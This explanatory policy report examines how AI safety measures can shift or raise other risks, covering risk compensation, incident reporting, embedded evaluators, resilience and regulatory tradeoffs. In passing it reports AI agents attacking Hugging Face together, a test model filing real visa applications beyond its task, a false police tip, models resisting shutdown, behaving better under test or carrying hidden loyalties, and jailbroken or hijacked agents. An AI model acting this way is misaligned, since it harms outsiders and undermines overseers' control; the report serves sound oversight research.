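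If the chance of harm is 30%, the developer keeps the model in the laboratory and the public is safe. If safety work cuts the chance to 10%, the developer releases the model, and society gets $20 billion in benefits but an expected loss of $50 billion. If more safety work cuts the chance to 2%, society gains overall. Guest and colleagues call the range where the developer releases the model but society expects a net loss, from 4% to 20% in this example, the "dangerous valley".

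Rules can stop safer models from leading developers to take greater risks. A regulator could refuse a licence to any model with more than a 4% chance of disaster, though officials could abuse this power too. Making the developer pay the full cost of a disaster would also work in principle. The developer would then release the model only if the chance of disaster were below 2%, which is more cautious than society needs. But no company could pay $500 billion after a catastrophe. To guard against mistaken confidence, Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release.

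### When safety research raises the risk

Robert Trager and four co-authors formalised this behaviour in 2022 in the safety-performance tradeoff model, where AI companies choose between safer and more capable systems. A safety breakthrough makes each system less dangerous, and companies can keep that gain or use it to build more capable systems. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, competition can wipe out the safety benefit.

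A much simpler example shows how a developer's response can cancel out a safety improvement. Suppose that a system's value to its developer equals its capability, c, and that the chance of disaster is h × c, where h is the hazard of the technology. A disaster leaves the developer with nothing, so on average it gets c × (1 − h × c). This is largest when c = 1/(2h), which makes the chance of disaster 50% whatever h is. If researchers halve h from 0.1 to 0.05, the developer raises capability from 5 to 10 and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. The 50% figure itself comes from the example's crude assumptions.

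If nobody knows how to build a system with a capability above 4, the developer builds 4 both before and after the breakthrough, even though it would like to build a stronger one, and the risk falls from 40% to 20%. In the model by Trager and co-authors, safety research likewise always helps when companies are already building the most capable systems they can. Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies don't care much about safety.

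In that model, a safety improvement can raise total risk only if it works at every level of capability and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions restrictive and the result highly unlikely in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a more worrying result in a model of a race between two states. Each state's knowledge grows over time. At any moment a state can wait, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a state's enmity is how much it loses if the other wins, and a disaster is always worse than losing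 the race.

The table applies the model with one of the paper's own settings, a fairly low enmity of 0.3 and one state in the lead. It assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that neither wants to abandon:

| Chance that one use of the most powerful version causes a disaster | When the states use that version | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
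| 25% | Never, until they have mastered it | 4% |
| 19% | Only when they are level | 10% |
| 15% | Always | 16% |
| 10% | Always | 11% |
| 5% | Always | 5% |

In one example, research that cut the danger of a single use from 25% to 15% would roughly quadruple the overall risk, because both states would start using a version they had been afraid to use before. Once they always use it, further research steadily lowers the risk, but even a cut to 5% leaves the overall risk slightly higher than it was at the start. States that are more hostile to each other would already be using the dangerous version, so safety research starts to help them sooner. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that safety research is most likely to increase the risk between rivals who aren't very hostile to each other.

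*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh. Two companies can keep racing forever when the shared danger is low, but not when it is high.

### Are developers holding back?

All of this depends on developers holding something back out of fear, because a company that already does everything it can has no restraint to relax. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post about the economics of the effect, leaves open whether it is large or small for AI. A reply to the post expresses doubt that developers are showing any meaningful restraint, in which case safety work would simply be good.

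AI developers showed some restraint in 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic said it would delay its next model further if its protections weren't good enough by January. Under Anthropic's promise, the sooner the safety work succeeds, the sooner the company trains a stronger model. This rule is sensible, but it is also a form of risk compensation. It leaves people worse off only if the stronger model adds more danger than the safety work removed.

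The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced hacking requests, may be another case. OpenAI might not have released the model without those refusals. But nobody outside the company can know that, and competitors might have released a similar model anyway.

There is otherwise little direct evidence about developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, but this is evidence about rivalry, not about how people respond when the technology becomes safer. Companies may also weigh costs and benefits less neatly than the models assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that how much a safety measure reduces a system's usefulness may account for less than half of the measure's political feasibility.

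### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could be harmful even if it never makes anybody careless. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The kind thing is to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall and will help her climb higher, so she will fall farther. In their view, AI developers may be in the climber's position, with safety work as the chalk.

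The argument has four premises:

| Premise | What it claims about AI | How to deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | A serious safety failure will happen eventually | Safety might improve faster than danger grows, or developers might stop |
| Getting worse | The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be | Other measures could limit the damage from a powerful system |
| Comparison | Safety work means that AI will be more powerful when it first fails | Limits on capability could stop AI from growing stronger in the time gained |
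| Common decency | People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse | Few people would deny this |

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't grow more dangerous over time. They present the argument partly as a puzzle, in which reasonable steps lead to a conclusion most people will reject.

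The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose that without safety work the first failure would kill 10 million people, and that with it the first failure would come later and kill 20 million. If failure is certain, the safety work leads to 10 million more deaths. But if the work has a 60% chance of preventing failure altogether, the expected number of deaths is 8 million and the work is worth doing. To be worthwhile, safety work has to prevent failure more than half the time if delay doubles the damage, and more than two-thirds of the time if delay triples it.

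Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can keep preventing disaster as AI grows more powerful. The people who write the rules and build the safeguards make mistakes. Preventing all damage takes more and more precision, while causing damage takes none. And if the ability to cause harm and the ability to prevent it are evenly matched, chance will sometimes tip the balance toward harm, with worse results the later this happens. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they make failure certain only if AI keeps growing more powerful without end, and governments or developers could decide to limit that growth.

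The second premise has another weakness, which the paper discusses under the third. The size of the first disaster is a poor guide to the total damage. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. A rescuer who can save only the village still does good, even though the first explosion is now the much bigger one that destroys the town. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the later disasters may not be certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

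That answer depends on people learning from small disasters. No AI failure has yet killed 10,000 people, so nobody can check whether people would learn from one that large. The much smaller attack on Hugging Face did change how OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models, but people could learn from it only because investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done. Refusing to do safety work would also remove the people who find out why the first failure happened.

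## Responses meant to lower several risks at once

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was useful both to people who thought it was an accident, because it showed where the containment had failed, and to people who thought it was misalignment, because it showed how the agents had worked together. Some other responses may also lower several risks at once without raising another by much.

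A measure that lowers several risks at once usually acts on something they have in common, such as secrecy or weak computer security. It also avoids giving anyone new control over AI, or a lead that rivals will rush to close. In the earlier example, central control cut the risk of misuse from 6% to 3% but raised the risk of power concentration, so the total fell only from 14.3% to 13.4%. If better computer security in banks, hospitals and power companies instead cuts misuse only to 5%, with no side effects, the total also falls to 13.4%. If the same defences also stop some rogue AI systems and cut the risk of misalignment from 5% to 4.5%, the total falls to 12.9%, which is lower than under central control even though the risk of misuse falls by only a third as much.

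The extra half point is a coincident benefit. Such benefits are as easy to assert as side effects, and none of the proposals in the table has a long record against advanced AI:

| Measure | Risks it could lower | Possible side effect | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reporting | Accident, misalignment, misuse | Less candid records | Several incidents that came to light late |
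| Evaluators inside companies | Misalignment, accident, hidden loyalties | False confidence | A few investigations and pilots |
| Resilience | Misuse, misalignment | Too little control over attacks that defences can't stop | Long experience with human attackers |
| Spread access and checks on power | Power concentration | More ways to steal or misuse strong models | Mostly reasoning |
| Antitrust protection in return for open models | Power concentration | Misuse of the released models | None; nobody has tried it |

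### Narrow measures and blunt ones

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, written by Anderljung and Hazell for the research organisation GovAI, divides measures against misuse by the stage at which they act. In the case of fake sexual images of real people, for example, a developer can stop its model from producing sexual images and keep the weights private (capability intervention). A social media company can find the images and block them (harm mitigation). The police can prosecute whoever made them, and courts can compensate the victims (harm response).

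Measures that act early tend to block more legitimate use along with the misuse. For example, a model that refuses to write about violence hinders novelists as well as people planning attacks. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and prefer later measures where those work.

They are mainly concerned with lost benefits, but the same reasoning applies to countervailing risks. Unlike blocking a fake image on one website, limiting a capability gives power to whoever decides who may have it, and can leave defenders without tools. Hugging Face ran into the second problem in July, when the safeguards on a closed model blocked its work.

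Anderljung and Hazell think limits on capability are most justified when the harm would be very large, when later measures would not work well enough alone, or when the limit can be precise. An engineered pandemic meets the first two conditions, because nobody can recall a virus once it has been released and the threat of prison does not deter an attacker who is willing to die. As an example of a precise limit, they suggest that a developer monitor its model's outputs and restrict users who repeatedly produce harmful ones. If the monitoring were accurate, this would hardly affect other users.

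Responding to harm also assumes that someone can be held responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that act without instructions.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form and found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

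The Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies were obliged to disclose such incidents and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that it announced no penalty for companies that failed to disclose them. A week later its chair, Clayton, used the visa case to explain why the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026).

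The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An action that a hacker tricked the agent into taking doesn't count, because the agent was following an instruction. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

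Incident reports are more useful when they distinguish security breaches from misaligned model behavior. A company that files every strange event under "security breach" can't tell whether it needs better protection against hackers or a better-aligned model. Near misses add information because they are more common than accidents and can reveal a weakness before it causes harm.

Reporting requirements can address several risks at once. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would cover stolen weights, models that resist shutdown, and capabilities that could help someone attack critical infrastructure. Developers would have to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

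The main side effect is that a company with good lawyers may write vague reports or avoid investigating too closely. As Hoefer notes, a candid report may set out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor needs.

Officials tried to remove this fear in November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that they discussed ways for critical industries to report attacks without legal consequences. According to a Bloomberg story in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, the officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension.

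Protecting companies from penalties over what they report can lead to risk compensation, since a company that expects no penalty has less reason to pay for good security. A narrower rule would prevent the report from being used as evidence in court but leave the company liable for anything victims could prove in another way.

A more basic weakness of reporting is that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. Moran's seven-day limit would have started in late September, after most of the delay. CNA adds that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A reporting duty therefore works only if developers also keep good logs and review them.

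Reporting rules could also burden smaller companies. In 2025, California adopted the first state law requiring large AI developers to notify the state of safety incidents. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could consolidate the market power of the largest companies (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). The objection seems weaker for reporting than for licences, because a company with no incidents has little to report and doesn't have to wait for permission. The California law also protects whistleblowers, which helps when a company hides an incident.

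### What evaluators see inside a company

Evaluators who work inside a company can look for problems that the company missed. Outside testers used to get a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, and testing it doesn't show whether the company's own monitors work.

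Amodei's September proposal to admit evaluators led to several different arrangements. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who blogs as thezvi, gives the terms that OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | Who controls publication |
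|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest level (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic, middle level | More information | The evaluators, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic, highest level (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | The evaluators, though Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions |
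| OpenAI pilot (Apollo Research) | Selected models, training data and records, and conversations with staff | Apollo, though OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to some information from staff |

If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee and can't establish it independently, the attestation rule lets Apollo publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

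Evaluators with this much access could also reduce the risk of a coup, because while looking for misalignment they might notice that somebody had given a model a secret loyalty. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the only team that failed to find a model's hidden objective was the one without access to the model's weights and training data.

Outside scrutiny has already had some effect. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version as the two had discussed. Between February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

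The evaluators' independence is less secure. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and in a later agreement with METR, it gave up the right to veto findings.

The best evidence that outside evaluators depend on developers comes from METR and Redwood Research. After investigating the July attack, they acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But an evaluator can't investigate a company that stops inviting it, so even an honest one has a reason to soften its wording.

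Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter by evaluators, who argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. (Tom's Guide also reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The American Conservative had described the $1 billion as Anthropic's payment to Accenture, so the fee may be much smaller.)

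Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

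There may be too few evaluators. METR has six people inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but the small number of evaluators supports his point. Six people can study a few questions well, but the public might mistake their report for a full audit.

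In 2026, evaluators could expose dangers but could not stop a training run, and they could lose their access if a company withdrew it. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so evaluators would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

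### Defences that work whoever holds the model

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which doesn't depend on access to anyone's laboratory. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates the market and creates single points of failure. If only three companies may hold a dangerous model, a theft from one or an abuse by its owner can do great harm, and the rest of society has had little practice at defending itself.

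Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, because the harmful part of the plan isn't in the request. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message or which model they used. Narayanan and Kapoor also want the materials for biological weapons to be screened, and they expect many of these defences to help against misaligned AI too.

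Unlike limits on access, resilience still helps once a model's weights are public. It also does not give anyone control over who may use AI. Hugging Face's defence in July is a small example, since the company finished analysing the attack with an open model that it could run on its own servers.

But defenders have to keep up, and in November the Super Intelligence Force acknowledged that some could not. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that it urged regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI attacks had overwhelmed, because the risks had changed for organisations that had been reasonably protected shortly before. Officials who want companies to report attacks have a reason to sound understanding, so their statement doesn't measure how well defenders are keeping up. It does fit Epoch AI's experiment with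 Firefox, in which an open model turned published security fixes into working attacks.

Resilience is harder to achieve in biology than in software, because a software company can send out a fix overnight but a country needs months to make and distribute a vaccine. Screening can stop an attacker from buying materials, but it has to succeed every time. Resilience alone is therefore least convincing for the attacks that Anderljung and Hazell think justify limits on capability. Resilience and limits on capability can also work together, as when vetted partners fix flaws before everyone gets a model that can find them.

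The events of 2026 also weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give AI important tasks only after it has proved reliable on less important ones, so a dangerously literal system would fail early and harmlessly. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the model that filed the visa applications were still in testing, and they affected outsiders before anyone had decided to trust them with important tasks.

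Narayanan and Kapoor favor encouraging open-source AI because it helps defenders and spreads power, but they admit that it could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if such a thing is possible. They doubt that compromise between their view and that of people who fear superintelligence will work. However, better email filters and hospital security are useful on either view.

### Strong models for courts, legislatures and journalists

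Better security does little against a government or company that abuses power lawfully. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, discussed that problem in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. A small group that no longer needed human helpers could also act so fast that a court or legislature working at human speed might not understand what was happening until it was too late.

Hadshar therefore wants legislatures, judges and investigative journalists to have the most capable AI, so that the executive isn't the only one with it. She also wants the public to know what AI companies can do and what deals they make with governments. These measures could help against an open seizure of power as well as a gradual one, in which elections continue but a few people with better information make the important decisions.

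Publishing agreements between companies and governments is the easier of the two responses. It needs no new technology and gives nobody new power, though officials would have to withhold some military details and might be tempted to withhold more. Narayanan and Kapoor call improving transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, learning how capable a rival is can make the race more dangerous. This is a reason to publish who has agreed to what, rather than detailed measurements of each system.

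Giving more institutions strong models has larger side effects. Each new user gives thieves another way in, and a legislator's assistant could misuse a model as easily as an official could. It is also hard to keep the institutions independent of their suppliers. If a court relied on a model from the company it was judging, the company could influence which facts the judge noticed. The measure would then defeat its purpose by giving the company more power. Buying from several competing suppliers would help, as would open models that the court could run itself.

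Hadshar warns that measures aimed at one kind of power grab may only shift probability between actors. In an invented example, a company chief and a president each have a 2% chance of seizing power. Audits for secret loyalties cut the chief's chance to 1%. But if the president was afraid that military AI would betray them, and the audits make that AI trustworthy enough to use in a coup, the president's chance may rise to 3%. The two chances would still add up to 4%. Hadshar therefore leans towards measures that help people notice and resist any seizure of power, though she is uncertain about priorities. All of this rests on argument by analogy, and no country has tried this approach on a large scale.

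### Antitrust protection in return for open models

AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, but critics worry that this cooperation could become a cartel. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting the protection only to companies that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Cooperation could reduce theft of models, and the open releases would create price competition that a cartel would find hard to suppress.

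The proposal could also make ordinary users safer by drawing them away from Chinese models. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to fall under an attacker's control. More secure models would protect a business whose AI assistant reads a hostile email, but they would do little against a determined attacker, who can strip the safeguards from an American open model too.

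The authors admit that the workable range is narrow, because a release has to beat Chinese models, be safe enough to publish and not threaten the company's intellectual property. The range could vanish if a Chinese developer published a dangerous model, because an American model strong enough to compete with it might fail the risk evaluation. Evaluators could count only the danger that the American release added to what was already public, but then the least careful developer in the world would set the safety standard.

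A fixed schedule adds pressure on the evaluators. A company that needed a release approved by June to keep its legal protection would want a quick pass, and so might the customers waiting for the model. The schedule would have to allow for models that fail evaluation, which makes it less predictable and so less attractive to the developers it is meant to win over. The bargain looks most workable while open models are not very dangerous, which is also when it is least needed for safety.

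### Expiry dates, separated powers and review triggers

Lawmakers can limit the damage from a measure even when they can't predict its side effects. For example, an expiry date is useful when a measure's benefits come early and its harms build up. In the earlier example of central control, ending the policy after ten years would preserve its gain of 2 percentage points, while continuing it for forty years would turn that gain into a loss of 1 point. An expiry date works only if the agency in charge has not become too powerful to close.

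Dividing authority over AI oversight helps guard against its abuse. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would receive incident reports and would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours. If a government were misusing an AI system against its opponents, a report sent only to the executive would go to the people responsible, while a report to Congress would also reach someone with a reason to object. Similarly, one body could choose a company's evaluators and another could pay them. However, each extra body slows a response, and details of a security flaw are more likely to leak when more offices hold them.

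A review trigger ties a measure to an event instead of a date. Regulators could end a vetted-access scheme once a public open-weight model matched the restricted one in independent tests, since the scheme would no longer protect anyone but would still favour the approved companies. The number of evaluators embedded in a company could also rise as its models become more capable, as Krell suggests for Anthropic. Legislators would have to write the trigger before a crisis, while people are calm and no company yet depends on the result.

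Expiry dates can remove good rules as well as bad ones. American companies share warnings about cyber threats under a 2015 law that also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance rules. The law was due to expire in December 2026, just as officials were urging companies to report more AI attacks. Congress could avoid such gaps by requiring a review months before each expiry date and granting one short automatic extension if it has not voted, though this would also let a harmful law last a little longer.

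## How often responses move risk instead of reducing it

Expiry dates and review triggers are more useful if harmful side effects are common. Measuring how common they are would require a list of AI safety measures and a record of how each one affected every risk, including those it did not target. Nobody appears to have published such a dataset. The available substitutes are a survey of what experts expect, studies of other kinds of regulation, and a few events from 2025 and 2026.

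### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's anonymous answers in between. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts also saw other members' reasons and could change their ratings. This helps remove disagreements that come only from misreading a question.

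Panelists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Some volunteered, and volunteers may worry about AI more than other specialists do. The 24 risks condense a catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and include discrimination, fraud and misalignment. Panelists rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

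For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The scale described catastrophic outcomes in ten areas of harm, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, power failures across several countries, and a worldwide collapse of democracy.

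The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks. The table gives the panel's average chance of a catastrophe for the five risks that matter most here. The last column is simple arithmetic. So is the first figure for misalignment, which adds the reported fall of 8 points to the remaining 9%.

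| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 47% |

"Competitive dynamics" is the survey's name for racing. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or a failure. "Power centralization" is broader than power concentration because it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as control that nobody can check.

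The panel expected mitigation to reduce the average severity of all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. It expected the severity of racing to fall by more than half a point, which doesn't fit the worry that responses to AI risk will mostly speed up the race.

Power centralization fell the least of the five risks. Its level dropped by about two-fifths, but its share of the five figures' total rose from 19% (18 of 94 points) to 22% (11 of 51). One panelist called it perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, because the organisations that develop AI are often also the best placed to profit from it. The rise in share may simply mean that this risk is hard to reduce.

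### Why the survey can't reveal side effects

Saeri and colleagues did not ask about side effects, which they list as a limitation. Their questions also made side effects easy to miss. An expert on weapons judged how much mitigation would reduce the danger from weapons, and probably had measures against weapons in mind. Nobody asked that expert how those measures would affect power centralization unless they also claimed expertise in it.

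A side effect could therefore go unnoticed when a risk falls overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that measures against power centralization would cut that risk from 18% to 8%, and that measures against misuse would then add 3 points. The result would be 11%, the same as if weaker measures had cut the risk by 7 points with no side effects.

The experts also had different policies in mind. The survey described mitigation only briefly, because a figure such as a percentage of national income might have anchored people's answers without meaning much to them. One panelist thought the pragmatic answer to cyberattacks was for every side to have the capability, so that attack and defence balanced. Another proposed access controls and transparency requirements for disinformation. Spreading a capability and restricting it would probably have opposite effects on who holds power, but the survey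 counts both as "pragmatic mitigations".

A few panelists brought up side effects without being asked. One compared AI to knives: if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will make blunt knives, and a determined attacker will use a club. The law would take away a useful tool without stopping the violence, and limits on access to models raise the same worry. The same panelist thought that holding suppliers of computing power responsible for discrimination would mean giving up privacy altogether, since they would presumably have to watch what their customers did.

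The percentages are rough beliefs. For example, the 95% confidence interval for power centralization under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. One panelist wondered how much of the typical fall came from people's habit of adjusting numbers by a round 5 or 10.

The panel's probabilities may also all be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people. If the panel overstated every figure by the same factor, the proportional falls and the shares would still be right, but any judgment about whether a given risk is tolerable would be wrong.

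### What happened with older regulations

Regulators in other fields have had decades to observe side effects, but most of their evidence is individual cases. Graham and Wiener's book includes the recycling of lead batteries, which can shift lead poisoning to smelter workers and people living nearby, and the chlorination of drinking water, which kills dangerous microbes but may cause some cancers. They were looking for tradeoffs when they chose these cases, so the book can't show what fraction of rules produce one. They also reported that the number of tradeoff analyses by government agencies was "probably quite small".

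Medicine has something closer to a rate. Rascoff and Revesz cite the New York study of medical records that Wiener also used. It found that treatment caused an injury in 3.7% of hospital stays and that 14% of those injuries were fatal. That is about one death for every 190 stays. These figures don't show whether hospitals reduce risk overall, which depends on how many of the other patients would have died without treatment.

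The best-known attempt to count harmful regulations is *Do Federal Regulations Reduce Mortality* (2000), a monograph by Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi. They examined 24 federal regulations and concluded that most would probably increase risk by accident, but that total mortality risk fell.

Both results can be true if some rules save many lives. Suppose 13 of the 24 rules cause 5 deaths each and the other 11 save 50 lives each. Most of the rules backfire, but all 24 together save a net 485 lives. The number of responses that backfire is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole set is worth having.

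The harm in such counts is mainly indirect. Complying with a rule costs money, so people have slightly lower incomes and spend less on food, housing and medical care, and some of them die earlier. "Health-health analysis" compares these deaths with the lives a rule saves. Its cutoff is the amount of spending expected to cause one death. A rule that costs more than this for each life it saves is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

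Rascoff and Revesz report that Lutter and Viscusi, who co-wrote the monograph, put the cutoff at $15 million in a 1999 paper with John Morrall. Viscusi and James Broughel later revised it to $99.3 million, according to the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

Suppose a rule costs $300 million and directly saves 10 lives. The cost would cause 20 deaths at the older cutoff, a net loss of 10 lives, but only about 3 at the newer one, a net gain of 7. If the 2000 monograph used a cutoff close to the older one, some of the regulations it classified as harmful would look beneficial today.

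A rule can also waste money without raising risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued a life at about $6 million in 1999 dollars when it compared costs with benefits. A rule that cost $10 million per life saved would have failed that comparison but still reduced deaths, even at the lower cutoff.

In *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States* (2022), James Broughel and Dustin Chambers point out that few studies have measured how common counterproductive regulation is across the whole system. Using data from 2000 to 2014, they found that when federal regulation of a state's economy rose by 1%, an index of the state's mortality rose by 0.53% to 1.35%.

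If regulation caused the whole association, a 10% increase in regulation would raise mortality by roughly 5% to 14%, which is surprisingly large given that many rules are meant to save lives. States with many heavily regulated industries may also have other reasons for poor health. Broughel and Chambers report that their result held up when they changed the mortality measure and the control variables, but this kind of study can't easily rule out every such reason. Their study also combines rules that save lives with rules that have nothing to do with safety.

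These studies are a weak guide to AI policy. They mostly measure what people lose by paying for regulation, which Wiener doesn't count as a side effect. Responses to AI risk might backfire mainly through the behaviour of rivals, officials and users, rather than through household budgets. The studies do show that careful analysts can reach different answers about the same rules depending on a single number.

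People can also use arguments about side effects to block a rule. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a workplace health rule, arguing that its cost would reduce employment and make workers poorer and therefore less healthy. The office let the rule go ahead after a Senate hearing. Congress's auditors later concluded that the office had done the analysis incorrectly and had used it to get around a legal ban on weighing costs.

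### Looking for harms and missing benefits

Rascoff and Revesz trace the one-sidedness of tradeoff analysis to its history. The method developed in periods of opposition to regulation, first under President Reagan and then after Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994. Opponents of a rule had a reason to look for harm it might do, and analysts with other political views later adopted the method without asking whether it left something out.

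A US agency's narrow focus makes it miss a rule's good side effects as well as its bad ones. The White House and the courts then review the rule and make this worse, because they tend to ask only about the harms. The good side effects are never counted, so rules look worse than they are.

Coincident benefits are easy to find when people look for them. Doctors first used aspirin against pain and fever, and now also prescribe it to reduce the risk of heart attacks. Policies to cut greenhouse gases should also reduce ordinary air pollution. Artificial wetlands that clean wastewater also provide habitats for wildlife.

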